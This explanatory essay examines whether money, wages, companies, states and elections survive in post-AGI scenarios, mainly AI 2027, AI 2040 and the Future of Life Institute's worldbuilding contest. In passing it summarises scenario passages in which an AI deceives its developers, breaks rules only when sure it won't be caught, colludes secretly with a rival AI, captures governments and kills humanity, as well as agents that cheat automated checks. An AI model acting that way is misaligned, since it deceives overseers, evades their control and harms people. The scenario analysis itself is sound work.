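# Money, wages, firms and nation-states in scenarios of the world after AGI

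## What post-AGI scenarios are and what it means for an institution to persist

Post-AGI scenarios describe the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people can. Researchers, economists, charities and contest entrants have written them, and many keep much of the present, including salaries, dollars, companies, elections and borders. One of the most widely read is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In the more hopeful of its two endings, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, and by 2029 robots are common and many diseases have cures. There is still a stock market, which rises sharply, and most people are further than ever from being able to afford a Manhattan penthouse.

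Expensive penthouses and the stock market both survive in the scenario. Penthouses can stay expensive because, as the scenario points out, there are only so many of them, however rich everyone becomes. The stock market's survival is harder to explain. Investors trade shares partly because they disagree about which companies will do well, and companies issue shares because they need investors' money. Those reasons might still hold once one kind of software understands every business better than any investor or board, but that needs an argument, and the passage about the stock market doesn't give one.

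### AGI, superintelligence and scenarios

Writers set very different thresholds for AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets it at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. By loose enough definitions, AGI already exists. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of an "AGI era". As AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out, neither executive named a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists.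 George Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that the word's meaning has shifted, and that AI met some older definitions years ago but still falls short of others.

Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median respondent gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, but of the full automation of labour only by 2116. Many more recent forecasts give much earlier dates, but the 69-year gap suggests that respondents saw a machine able to do the work as quite different from an economy in which machines do it. Wages depend much more on the second. The definition of AGI here is therefore demanding and covers nearly all cognitive work, not just most of it.

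The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition. Their system reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time. They compare a group of that size to a large corporation or an entire research field, so superintelligence in their sense competes with whole organisations as well as with employees. They also stress that an operator can copy an AI together with everything it has learned, run the copies while there is demand, and then halt them. Schools, careers and salaries, by contrast, developed in a world where it takes twenty years to raise and train a skilled worker.

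A scenario is a detailed account of how events might unfold. It may be offered as a forecast, a recommendation or an exercise, and a reader needs to know which before drawing any conclusion from a company or a parliament that appears in it. *AI 2027* is a forecast. It was written one period at a time, by repeatedly asking what would happen next, until it reached an ending in which AI development races ahead. The hopeful ending was written later, by going back to the branching point and asking what would most likely leave humans in control. The Manhattan penthouses therefore belong to a branch whose general outcome was chosen before its details. *AI 2027* endorses neither branch as a plan.

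The same group, the AI Futures Project, has since written *AI 2040*, a plan in which the American and Chinese governments hold superintelligence back from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", though it thinks the plan is plausible enough to aim for. Contest entries are even further from forecasts. The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding Competition* asked entrants for a year-by-year timeline from 2022 to 2045, in a world where AGI has existed for at least five years and the future looks bright. Its announcement, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, required the worlds to be plausible and aspirational, but not necessarily the most probable.

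Economists' models are simpler scenarios that reduce the world to a few quantities, such as output, capital and wages. They usually assume that property is secure and calculate the rest. Governments and research organisations also run exercises in which players respond to an imagined crisis. According to Sarma and colleagues, participants in a series of AGI wargames in 2024 recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

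### Persistence in name and in function

An institution persists in name if it keeps its title and outward form, whatever it now does. It persists in function if it still does the job that explains why it exists. Walter Bagehot made a similar distinction within a single government in *The English Constitution* (1867), separating the "dignified" parts of a constitution, which win and hold the population's reverence, from the "efficient" parts, by which it actually "works and rules".

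The British crown fits the distinction well. A bill that has passed Parliament needs the monarch's assent to become law, and the monarch can still legally refuse. The last to do so was Queen Anne, who withheld assent from a bill to settle the militia in Scotland on 11 March 1708. She acted on the advice of ministers, as a Franco-Jacobite invasion fleet was on its way and the militia might have proved disloyal. In the three centuries since, the title, the ceremony and the legal power have all survived, while the work of governing has moved to the prime minister and the cabinet. The crown has kept the function of winning the population's reverence, which Bagehot considered one of the jobs that a successful constitution has to do.

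The Roman Senate is a more extreme case, and a more confusing one, because its formal powers grew as its real power declined. Under the first emperors, the Senate gained legislative, judicial and electoral powers from the popular assemblies. It was legally the emperor's equal, but a council of his advisers controlled which bills came before it, and ambitious men wanted a seat mainly for the prestige. Although the Senate in theory elected each new emperor, the army actually chose him. Senators still met in Rome for some six centuries after Augustus took power, and in Constantinople for much longer.

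A full calendar and a long list of powers are poor evidence that an institution still does its job. A better test is who prevails when the institution comes into conflict with another power. When the Roman succession was in dispute, the legions usually settled it. The same test applies to fiction and forecasts. A scenario in which citizens vote every four years shows little about democracy until a vote produces a result that the people in control of the AI would like to overturn. In both of the cases above, the country still had a government, but someone else had taken over the institution's job.

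### Derived assumptions, stipulated assumptions and unexamined defaults

Whether an institution would last is a separate question from whether a scenario gives any reason to think it would. The second question has three possible answers.

Suppose a scenario set in 2050 still has human judges, and its author explains that voters distrust verdicts from machines, politicians still need votes, and parliament has therefore allowed only people to be judges. The survival of human judges is then a *derived assumption*, meaning one that the author argues for from stated premises. A reader who doubts it can challenge those premises. Voters might come to prefer verdicts that are quick, cheap and accurate, or politicians might stop needing votes.

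An economist might write "let landowners' titles be as secure as they are today" and work out what happens to farm rents. The secure titles are a *stipulated assumption*, which the economist openly fixes for the model without claiming anything about how secure they would really be. Contest rules can also stipulate assumptions. The Future of Life Institute's rules specified that in 2045 the United States, the European Union and China have kept a steady, if uneasy, balance of power. An entry with a functioning United States in it therefore mostly reflects the rules and is little evidence of what the entrant expects.

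Finally, an institution in a scenario can be an *unexamined default*, meaning that the writer carried it over from the present without noticing or arguing for it. For example, in a story about a city run by a superintelligence, machines can build a house overnight, but the heroine lies awake because she is two months behind on her mortgage. Nobody has argued that banks still lend, that people still need to borrow from them, or that anyone would evict her.

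These labels describe how an assumption is supported, not whether it is true, so a default can be right and a carefully derived assumption can be wrong. Silence is also ambiguous, since an author may have considered mortgages and then cut the paragraph. A single detail can fall under more than one label. *AI 2027* explains the high price of a Manhattan penthouse by scarcity, but takes for granted that penthouses still have private owners who sell to the highest bidder. Stipulations can mislead when they are quoted out of context. If someone quotes the economist's result about rents without the "let", readers may mistake an assumption made for convenience for a finding.

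### Three periods

Scenarios often fail to distinguish three periods in which an institution's prospects can be very different. In the first years after AGI, nearly all laws, contracts, buildings and office-holders date from before it. The following decades allow time to replace most of them. The far future involves settlements beyond the solar system and minds that may have little in common with ours. The hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, for example, moves from the booming stock market of 2029 to the settlement of the solar system, with plans to go beyond, in a few paragraphs.

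How long the first period would last is uncertain. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes society. An engineer who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. AI may well be quicker, because software spreads over existing networks (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a capable enough system could help deploy itself.

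In the second period, the economy of *AI 2040* roughly doubles every year, according to Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox's summary of the scenario. Ten such doublings would multiply output by 1,024. The present world economy doubles about every twenty years, so it would need two centuries to grow as much, and two centuries ago most of today's states did not exist. Institutions need not wear out at a fixed rate per doubling, but the AI would be changing too. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the software, grows about tenfold a year. If that held for a decade, someone could run about ten billion copies of an AI for each one they can run today, which is more copies than there are people. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a series of upheavals may be a better picture than a single step, in which case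 an institution that survived the arrival of AGI intact would still have later upheavals to face.

In the first years, the human judges are fairly safe to assume, since they are already in office and removing them takes time and political effort. Twenty years on, most disputes might arise between AI systems that make thousands of contracts a second, and a court that needs two years for a case would decide very few of them, even with every judge still on the bench. In the far future, distance alone would delay justice, since an appeal from a settlement at the nearest star would take more than four years to reach Earth and the ruling would take as long to get back.

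### Four questions about any institution

The same four questions apply to money, wages, property, firms, states and elections alike:

1. What job does the institution do?
2. Which conditions make it the way that job gets done?
3. Does the scenario itself remove those conditions?
4. If it does, what would replace the institution?

The third question matters most, and it can be answered without predicting the future because it only tests whether a scenario is consistent with its own premises. If machines do all the work in a scenario, any wages in it need an explanation other than a shortage of workers. However, the answer bears much more on whether an institution keeps its function than on whether it keeps its name. People who enjoy an institution's titles and incomes will defend them long after the original reason for them has gone, as senators did for six centuries.

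The medical licence shows how the questions work. Its job is to protect patients, who mostly cannot judge a doctor's competence. Licensing individual doctors makes sense because people practise medicine, because they differ in skill, and because investigating a doctor would be too much work for each patient. In a scenario where AI makes the diagnoses and robots operate, there are no human practitioners, and most of the differences in skill disappear because copies of one system are equally good or equally bad. Patients still cannot judge competence for themselves, so the licence's job remains. One thorough examination of the system, repeated whenever its makers change it, would probably replace many thousands of examinations of individual doctors, though the health ministry might well still call the result a medical licence.

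## Which institutions AI 2027, AI 2040 and similar forecasts keep

*AI 2027* has two endings, and a committee vote in October 2027 determines which one follows. The committee must decide whether OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field, should keep using its newest AI despite warning signs that the system is working against it. In the hopeful "slowdown ending", the committee votes to slow down, and the stock market later booms while penthouses are scarce. If the company carries on instead, the result is the "race ending", in which AI kills humanity in 2030.

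AI 2027 describes the economy of 2028 in almost identical sentences in both of its endings, changing little more than the name of the AI. In both, people lose their jobs but are happy to go, because copies of the AI in government manage the transition so well. Growth and tax revenues soar, and politicians become unusually generous to people without work.

### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

AI companies are the first institutions to change. In November 2027 the president uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government direct private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of the five American companies closest behind OpenBrain. OpenBrain buys most of their computing power, and its share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain still has shares and a chief executive, but an Oversight Committee of technology executives and government officials, including the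 president, must approve any change to the document that sets out the AI's goals. The merger is a derived assumption because the AI Futures Project gives reasons for it: a Chinese competitor is catching up, and the other companies' leaders accept "soft nationalization" in return for a place in the merged project.

In *AI 2027*, a company can still buy factories with its shares in early 2028. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion and wants car factories that it can convert to make robots. A footnote explains that a fraction of a percent of its equity is enough to buy them (half a percent would be $50 billion), and that the factories' owners expect huge profits and are eager to become partners. The owners are betting that those profits will still belong to shareholders a few years later. By 2029, people can see that almost all government revenue will soon come from taxing the AI companies or perhaps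 from nationalising them, and these two outcomes would affect shareholders very differently.

The presidential election of 2028 takes place on schedule. The committee controls an AI that would be the best campaign adviser in the world, and it gives both major parties equal access. Some members support this on principle, and others because a whistleblower might expose them and Congress, the public and the courts would react badly. Every member can also read the logs of every conversation with the AI, so nobody can get secret help. The fairness of the election is another derived assumption, which depends on the committee's members not all supporting the same candidate.

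The election is a weak test of democracy, though. The vice president wins easily, and the committee includes the president and several of his allies but few supporters of the opposition. Voters have chosen the candidate the committee was more likely to favour, so the scenario doesn't show what would have happened if the other candidate had won. The AI Futures Project attributes the vice president's recovery, from far behind in March, to greater openness, a slower arms build-up and a treaty with China. But in May OpenBrain had also released a superhuman AI to the public with instructions to improve public feeling about AI. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, the public doesn't know about these instructions. The project doubts that such a powerful committee and working elections could coexist for long.

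In this ending, new medicines still need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, where superintelligent "bureaucrats" now help the staff approve cures at unprecedented speed. The agency exists partly because companies have reasons to overstate how well their drugs work, so someone independent should check. Here, copies of the same AI probably help both to design the drugs and to approve them. They might do both jobs superbly, but an error or a hidden motive in one copy would very likely be present in the others, and separating the maker from the inspector would then protect nobody. The FDA has kept its name and procedures, but whether it still serves its function depends on whether the AI is trustworthy, which the regulator cannot determine.

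The scenario keeps wages in two kinds of work but explains only one of them. In the summer of 2028, factories run day and night with newly recruited human workers, while AIs watch through cameras and tell each worker exactly how to install each piece of equipment. Robots can already match human dexterity for most movements, but there are too few of them and the Pentagon gets the first ones. As long as that shortage lasts, factories have a reason to pay people. No shortage explains the "makeshift government jobs" of 2029, and people don't need these jobs in order to eat because they also receive a generous basic income. The word "makeshift" suggests some awareness that the jobs are odd, but the scenario gives no reason why a government would pay for work that machines could do better.

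The basic income comes out of ordinary politics. In late 2027 Congress passes a few one-off payments for displaced workers, modelled on those of the COVID-19 pandemic, and by May 2028 both parties promise a basic income to anyone who loses a job. Basic income and foreign aid then end poverty even in developing countries. Inequality still grows, as owners of the right AI investments get much richer than everyone else and billionaires become trillionaires. Money does lose one of its uses, because it can't buy a seat on the committee that controls the AIs, and the committee's few members rank above even the richest tycoon.

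By 2030 most countries have lost their independence. In July 2028 the American and Chinese AIs secretly agree that the Chinese AI will abandon its own government in exchange for a share of the resources of space. Two years later the AIs turn pro-democracy protests in China into a bloodless coup, followed by elections, and similar events occur in other countries. Countries then join a highly federal world government "under United Nations branding but obvious U.S. control". The United Nations survives in name but is almost the opposite of today's organisation, whose members are legally sovereign and which can rarely compel powerful states to act.

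### The race ending of *AI 2027*

In the AI Futures Project's race ending, politics stays familiar for so long because an AI called Agent-5 works through the existing establishment. By December 2027 it could plausibly launch a coup, but people might still manage to switch it off. Instead, it gives senators and officials excellent advice, trades favours among them, and breaks the rules only when it is extremely sure it won't get caught. Politics becomes friendlier and less partisan that winter. Here too, the government's survival is a derived assumption, which follows from an untrustworthy AI finding the government useful.

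Financial markets and wages also remain. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars in special economic zones, where the government waives most regulations so that AI can build factories quickly. Displaced workers move there for "eye-popping salaries and equity packages". As in the slowdown ending, they earn so much because robots are still scarce, and they take detailed instructions from the AI through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Outside investors still trade claims on the zones' profits, but the AI acts as a central planner inside the zones, deciding what to build without a market.

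By 2029 people realise that they are obsolete. People in a few niche industries still have something to sell to the robot economy. Everyone else collects a luxurious basic income or performs what the project calls a "charade" of working, in which managers still manage and leaders still lead. The Dow Jones share index passes one million, about 25 times its level when the scenario appeared. The presidential election of November 2028, which gets several passages in the slowdown ending, isn't mentioned. It may well have taken place, but the result doesn't affect the plot.

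In AI 2027's race ending, a joint successor to the American and Chinese AI systems has filled its special economic zones by early 2030 and wants the land where people live. It gets permission with little trouble, because trillions of dollars are at stake and it has captured both government and media. About three months later it releases biological weapons. Permits, share prices and leaders still existed that spring, but they had offered no protection for at least two years. AI 2027 puts the last plausible chance of human control in December 2027.

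In the AI 2027 ending where humanity dies out, office work survives in name only. The AI breeds human-like creatures that sit in "office-like environments" all day, look at readouts and excitedly approve of everything, because their approval satisfies some of the AI's drives.

### Work and the dividend in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the same group published in July 2026, is a recommendation, so its institutions partly reflect what the group wants. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario assumes America makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves believably and cheats when it has a reason to. The American government's wisdom is therefore a stipulated assumption, and China's consent to the plan is a derived one. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the group gives the plan, or something like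 it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

Under the plan, the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown, and in the mid-2030s they pause AI at about the level of the best human experts. AI at that level is enough to take most jobs, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans are in paid work. In place of wages, the government pays a "citizen's dividend", a basic income under a name that its supporters think will be more popular. Most goods become much cheaper, so a fixed sum in dollars would soon mean very little, and the government ties the dividend to the production of compute instead. The plan gives this reason for the tie to compute, but it doesn't explain why the dollar is still in use.

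Published accounts of the size of the dividend differ. Astral Codex Ten says it starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, a news story that quotes the scenario, gives $45,000 in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a detailed review on the forum LessWrong, also gives $45,000 in 2032.

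The second set of figures fits better with the rest of the plan, which funds the dividend from fees that companies pay for permits to make robots and computer chips. In a passage that the review quotes, the United States allows 80 million robots in 2032 at roughly $200,000 per permit, which would raise $16 trillion if every robot needs a permit. Paying $45,000 to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $12 trillion, or three quarters of that, and according to Benzinga the plan distributes the "majority" of the fees. Alexander's $25,000 would use less than half of the robot fees alone. His two figures also differ by a factor of 64, which would take three years of fourfold annual growth, but his dates are only two years apart. He may have worked from an earlier draft or put the start a year too late.

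By either account, nearly all Americans live on money that the state collects from the owners of machines. People elsewhere do much worse. Benzinga reports that the American government also pays about four billion adults abroad, excluding China because it has its own AI boom, an average of $1,200 a year, rising to $10,000 by 2035. An American adult would then receive a hundred times as much as an adult in Nigeria or Portugal, solely because of citizenship. Today a Nigerian can narrow the gap by moving to a country with higher wages. When hardly anyone earns a wage, citizenship matters more than it does now, and who can get it would surely become one of the most bitter questions in politics. Alexander describes sharing AI wealth with other countries as not strictly necessary but "a nice gesture for our utopian scenario", so the payments abroad look more like an assumption of the scenario than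 a result of bargaining.

### Growth limits, companies and governments in *AI 2040*

The yearly doubling that Rodriguez and Cox report is a limit that countries set on their own growth. More specifically, in the passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, countries limit their production of robots and compute to fourfold growth a year, and growth in total output is a consequence. American output grows by a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, doubling about every 14 months. The reviewer finds even this high and would expect about 30–60%. At 30%, output would take more than two and a half years to double, which is still faster than any large economy has ever grown.

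The limit exists mainly because two nation-states, America and China, fear each other. Alexander points out that if America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, after ten years America would be nine times the size of China and could easily crush it. The two governments therefore keep AI-driven industry inside special economic zones that both can monitor. Other countries mostly have little say, and follow the rules in exchange for data centres and a share of the wealth. Alexander calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

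Private companies survive, and in greater numbers than in *AI 2027*. Today's developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, still train and sell AI, but their data centres are monitored and their research is open to everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Rodriguez and Cox that this turns AI into a commodity. Because the research is open, many equivalent products compete, and no company is strong enough to manipulate elections. Transparency rules for AI resemble those for listing ingredients on food labels.

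The assumption that the AI companies stay privately owned has less support. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement noted that the plan considers many alternatives but not a US government takeover of the companies. The reader argued that the legal powers exist, and that once AI is the main issue in an election, candidates will compete to offer the most drastic and simple solution. The objection is good, especially since the same group had an American president use those powers in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Unlike that scenario, *AI 2040* aims to spread control of AI widely, and nationalisation would concentrate it, which is a good reason to recommend private ownership but a poor reason to expect it.

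Elections also continue, and voters use them well, choosing the dividend when AI threatens their livelihoods. Alexander anticipates doubts about where the political will would come from, and answers that voters, politicians and journalists would consult trustworthy AI forecasters before deciding. The forecasters could show which policies would work, but people often vote against policies they know would work because someone else would benefit. The plan relies on wealth to overcome this, since a large enough surplus can pay everybody off.

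Kokotajlo also argues that society would change more slowly than technology, because AIs may think a hundred times faster than people but social change has to wait for people. Since people would have AI assistants to help them, he expects a pace somewhere in between, which would seem very rapid to people but like "hidebound tradition" to an AI. The argument supports the survival of habits and loyalties much better than the survival of particular organisations. Kokotajlo expects the political factions of 2037 to have little in common with today's.

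The largest change comes in 2040. Once researchers are very certain that AIs share human values, governments hand them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer", while people keep the "policy layer". The American president and the leader of China still make day-to-day decisions, but an AI controls the missiles and refuses to launch them if someone attempts a coup and orders a nuclear strike. The rationale is that people are by then the cause of nuclear war and broken treaties, so a reliable AI with the final say would prevent both.

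This roughly reverses the position of the British crown, since the AI's refusal would be decisive and the elected leader couldn't override it. By the earlier test, the AI would be the sovereign even if it never had to act, because it would prevail in a conflict. Human governments could still do a great deal, including setting taxes, building cities and debating school policy. But a state that can't decide whether to go to war has lost the power most people would name first if asked what makes a state independent.

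China's political system survives in *AI 2040*, and its leader keeps the same role as the American president, whereas in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* the AIs overthrow it. The group may have changed its mind about what is likely, but the document's purpose is probably a better explanation. *AI 2040* proposes a deal that China's government would have to sign, and that government would hardly agree to its own removal.

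### How much AI each scenario assumes

The survival of a parliament or company is more surprising when the AI around it is more capable. Both endings of *AI 2027* have superintelligence by the middle of 2028, so every institution that survives into 2029 coexists with it. The dividend, the competing companies and the last 8% of workers in *AI 2040* exist in a world with AGI but without superintelligence, so they provide little evidence about what would survive superintelligence.

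Some well-known sets of scenarios include futures that never reach AGI. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes several futures with two endings each. In one future, "Plateau", developers run short of training data, and AI agents learn to cheat the automated checks on their work instead of mastering their tasks. American investment stalls, Europe builds on openly available models, and AI remains useful only in narrow applications. Real AI has since advanced well beyond what "Plateau" describes for 2026. Companies and salaries survive in this scenario because people still do most of the work, so it doesn't belong in a count of how many post-AGI scenarios keep wages.

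Readers also disagree about what superintelligence could do. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted by thezvi (2026) in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, finds all of *AI 2040* implausible and sees a "chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people who, like him, don't. For people on Lee's side, institutions survive because the machines can't do everything. The AI Futures Project can't use that explanation, so it needs other reasons for institutions to survive, such as a divided committee, a cautious AI or a treaty.

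### The three worlds compared

In the table below, each label (derived, stipulated or default) applies to the words before it.

| | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | *AI 2027*, race ending | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability | Superintelligence from April 2028 | Superintelligence by mid-2028 | Level of top human experts from about 2035, superintelligence in 2040 |
| Money | Dollars, shares and taxes continue (default) | Dollars continue and the Dow passes one million (default) | Dollars continue (default), but the dividend follows compute (derived) |
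| Wages | Factory pay while robots are scarce (derived), then makeshift government jobs (default) | Very high factory pay while robots are scarce (derived), then pretend jobs (default) | The dividend replaces most wages (derived) |
| Firms | One dominant AI company under a committee (derived) | Investors still own companies (default), but AI plans production in the zones (derived) | Many AI companies compete (derived) under private owners (default) |
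| States | A world government under American control (derived) | Governments continue because the AI finds them useful (derived) | People set policy and AI has the final say from 2040 (derived); America governs wisely (stipulated) |
| Borders | Countries remain as parts of a federation (default) | Countries remain until 2030 (default) | Each country limits its growth (derived), and income depends on citizenship (default) |
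| Elections | The 2028 election is mostly fair (derived) | The 2028 election goes unmentioned (default) | Voters choose well (stipulated) |

The derived entries mostly concern states and AI companies, the subjects the AI Futures Project most wanted to work out. Its forecasters focus on who controls AI and argue carefully about committees, treaties and coups, but they give money much less attention. In all three worlds, people are still paid in dollars after upheavals that have ended most jobs, and the only monetary question the forecasters answer explicitly is how to adjust one payment for falling prices.

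### Why these worlds look so familiar

Some of the familiarity comes from the need to tell a story that readers can follow. In *Plan A by AI 2040*, thezvi calls the plan halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty, and expects it to err, as most science fiction does, towards a world that people can understand and relate to. The review also reports that Richard Ngo, who helped to critique the drafts, and many other readers found it hard to tell which parts of the plan are things to aim for and which are there for realism. The AI 2040 group has published a supplement that separates the two.

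The plan's epilogue covers the years after superintelligence. One of the plan's authors at the AI Futures Project has said that by then people should mostly hand such problems over to the AIs. But a story that stopped at the handover would have been rather empty, so the group sketched concrete solutions. The human institutions in the epilogue are therefore illustrations of what the AIs might come up with, not predictions.

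Editing for a political audience also played a part. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that the group moved its material on the far future out of the main text because it worried that descriptions of the type of auction to use in deciding "who gets how many galaxies" would put off Washington policymakers. The material is now in the epilogue and a supplement, so someone who reads only the main text gets a more ordinary future than the one the group has in mind.

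Even the part that seemed too strange for Washington contains auctions, owners and tradable claims. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that if people can sell their claims in space for assets on Earth, those who were rich before AGI will end up with much of the universe, permanently. The critic points out that the right to sell is "a design choice, not a law of nature", and that societies already forbid the sale of organs and of most pension rights.

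## Which institutions the Future of Life Institute's contest entries keep

The forecasts in *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* come from one small group, whereas the 2022 worldbuilding contest drew 352 people in 144 teams from 44 countries, according to the Future of Life Institute, the charity that ran it. Twenty worlds became finalists. The contest's rules fixed in advance some of the answers about which institutions survive AGI, which limits the entries' use as a broad survey of what people expect.

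### The rules and the questions

The first prize was $20,000. There were also two second prizes of $10,000, five third prizes of $2,000 and ten fourth prizes of $1,000, with more for larger teams. The timeline needed two events and one figure for every year. Each team also had to write two short stories about a day in 2045, answer a set of questions, and make a piece of art, music or video. Seven ground rules applied to every world:

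- The year is 2045.
- AGI has existed for five years or more.
- Technology is advancing fast, and AI is transforming one sector after another.
- The US, the EU and China have kept up a steady, if uneasy, balance of power.
- India, Africa and South America are quickly becoming major players.
- No major war or other global catastrophe has happened.
- The world isn't dystopian, and its future looks bright.

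In the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre, one of the organisers, explained that the contest's fourth rule excluded both a single world government and a world of countless small powers. Entrants had to follow this rule even if they expected AGI to bring an end to the great powers.

Some readers of the launch post, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, thought the rules contradicted each other. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and concluded that no story could both be plausible and obey the rules. An organiser replied that forecasters on the website Metaculus gave about a 20% chance of a gap longer than five years. The organisers had kept the rest of the world similar in a spirit of "varying one thing at a time", but the balance between America and China isn't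 separate from AGI, since a lead in AI is one of the things most likely to upset it.

Another commenter suggested a way round the problem. "AGI" is a vague term, so an entrant could apply it to whatever AI exists seven years before the great upheaval, then describe society two years before the upheaval. Such a world would follow all the rules, but its banks and parliaments would survive only because the upheaval had not happened yet.

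The rules didn't cover money, wages, companies or elections, so what entrants did with these is more informative. Even so, the set questions steered entrants towards existing institutions. Entrants were asked who holds national power in the US, the EU and China, how unequal wealth is, and how long the richest 1% and the poorest 20% live. The suggested example of a yearly figure was a 25% rise in GDP. An entrant who had abolished money would have had trouble filling in the form. Entrants were also asked for one new social institution, but not for one that had disappeared or whether people still earned wages, which made it easy to add new institutions and keep the old ones.

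### What happened to countries

"Core Central", a second-prize entry by seven Cambridge researchers, comes closest to breaking the rule about great powers. Their own centre, CSER, describes the world in *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). A supercomputer under Antarctica directs a network of AI systems called "Cores", which help to run continents, regions and services such as health. The European Union and similar unions in South America and Africa grow into federations, and by 2043 every national government has built the Cores into its administration. John Burden, a member of the team, said in an interview on the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* podcast that leaders would find it hard to refuse, because people in the countries that had joined would live visibly better.

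Burden says the timeline ends when countries are about to vote on whether to merge, although the podcast's host describes the result as a single world government. The organisers had excluded a world government, so stopping just before the vote keeps the entry within the rules, though the timing may be a coincidence.

By then the merger would change little. The Cores deal with the public through "Avatars", human-like AIs that work as teachers, doctors, therapists and diplomats. CSER notes that Avatars constantly exchange information with the Cores and with each other. If France and Brazil both send Avatars to negotiate a fishing treaty, the same system represents both countries. Embassies can stay open, but the bargaining they exist to do happens within that system. When the host asked how one system could serve countries with conflicting interests, Burden wasn't sure how to answer.

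"Digital Nations", a third-prize world by a team of three in Kenya, separates countries from territory. Rising seas drive most Tongans abroad, but the United Nations still recognises Tonga as a state. Other communities then want the same status and issue their own passports and currencies, and people hold several citizenships at once. Some of the new nations have AI founders, who recruit human citizens by persuasion. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* interview with the team, the real island state of Tuvalu announced plans for a digital nation less than a year after the contest.

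Conrad Whitaker, one of the team's three members, described most of these digital nations as clubs with power, which people can join and leave freely. Freedom to leave protects members from bad rulers, but it also makes it hard for a digital nation to tax anyone who objects. Digital nations take over the passport and the sense of belonging, but they can't catch a burglar in Nairobi, so they would still need an ordinary state for policing. In the team's scenario, parts of Africa also open their borders to trade and travel, a much more familiar change that might matter more to most people there.

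The Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* lists "Peace Through Prophecy", by Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley, as a second-place entry. In this scenario, places compete by trying out forms of government. Chinese provinces use AI to set taxes and compare policies. Charter cities, which have partial legal independence from their countries, test new regulations in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia. Virtual reality lets people work from anywhere, so small towns advertise for surfers, heavy-metal fans or members of a particular faith. Successful approaches spread, and governments become more competent.

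The governments in this entry need to be capable. In 2038, military AI systems in the South China Sea misread each other's manoeuvres, and for about a day America and China each believe that the other is invading. The shock leads to the Delhi Accords of 2040, which merge all the leading AI projects into one international research effort. Every entry had to have the great powers survive, but this one also supports that assumption by explaining how their governments became capable enough to do so.

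"Crossing Points", another second-place world according to the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* podcast, assumes that national rivalry survives too. Its countries have a virtual arena to fight in.

### What happened to voting

Americans in "Peace Through Prophecy" still elect a Congress, but it maintains an index of national success instead of passing laws directly. The index is built from measures such as life expectancy, social trust and GDP. When someone proposes a law, traders in a prediction market bet on whether it would raise or lower the index. If traders expect a rise, and the law is easy to understand and respects basic rights, it passes automatically. This system is known as futarchy.

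Under futarchy, traders try to forecast accurately because their winnings can buy something, so this world has a better reason to keep money than the world of *AI 2027* does. The harder problem is that traders may no longer disagree. A market combines what different people know, and if every trader consults an equally good AI, there may be little left to combine. The price would then be roughly the AI's own forecast, which Congress could get by asking the AI directly.

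The third-prize world "AI for the People" drops elections. America and Britain choose their lawmakers by lot, as courts choose jurors. Chi Rainer Bornfree, who wrote it with two others, argued in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* interview that a random panel represents the population, including people who would never run for office, better than politicians do. Bornfree answered Plato's objection that nobody would let random citizens build a warship by saying that politics rarely has one best solution for an expert to find. Bornfree added that people learn politics by doing it, and that specialists could testify before panels as they do before the Senate. Government by lot also gives people something to do once AI has taken their jobs.

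The panels' weak point is their briefing. Bornfree agreed with the host that AI could help panel members learn about a subject, if it made things up less often than the systems of the time did. But newcomers are less able than career politicians to notice a slanted briefing, so whoever controlled the AI could steer panel after panel even if the lottery was fair.

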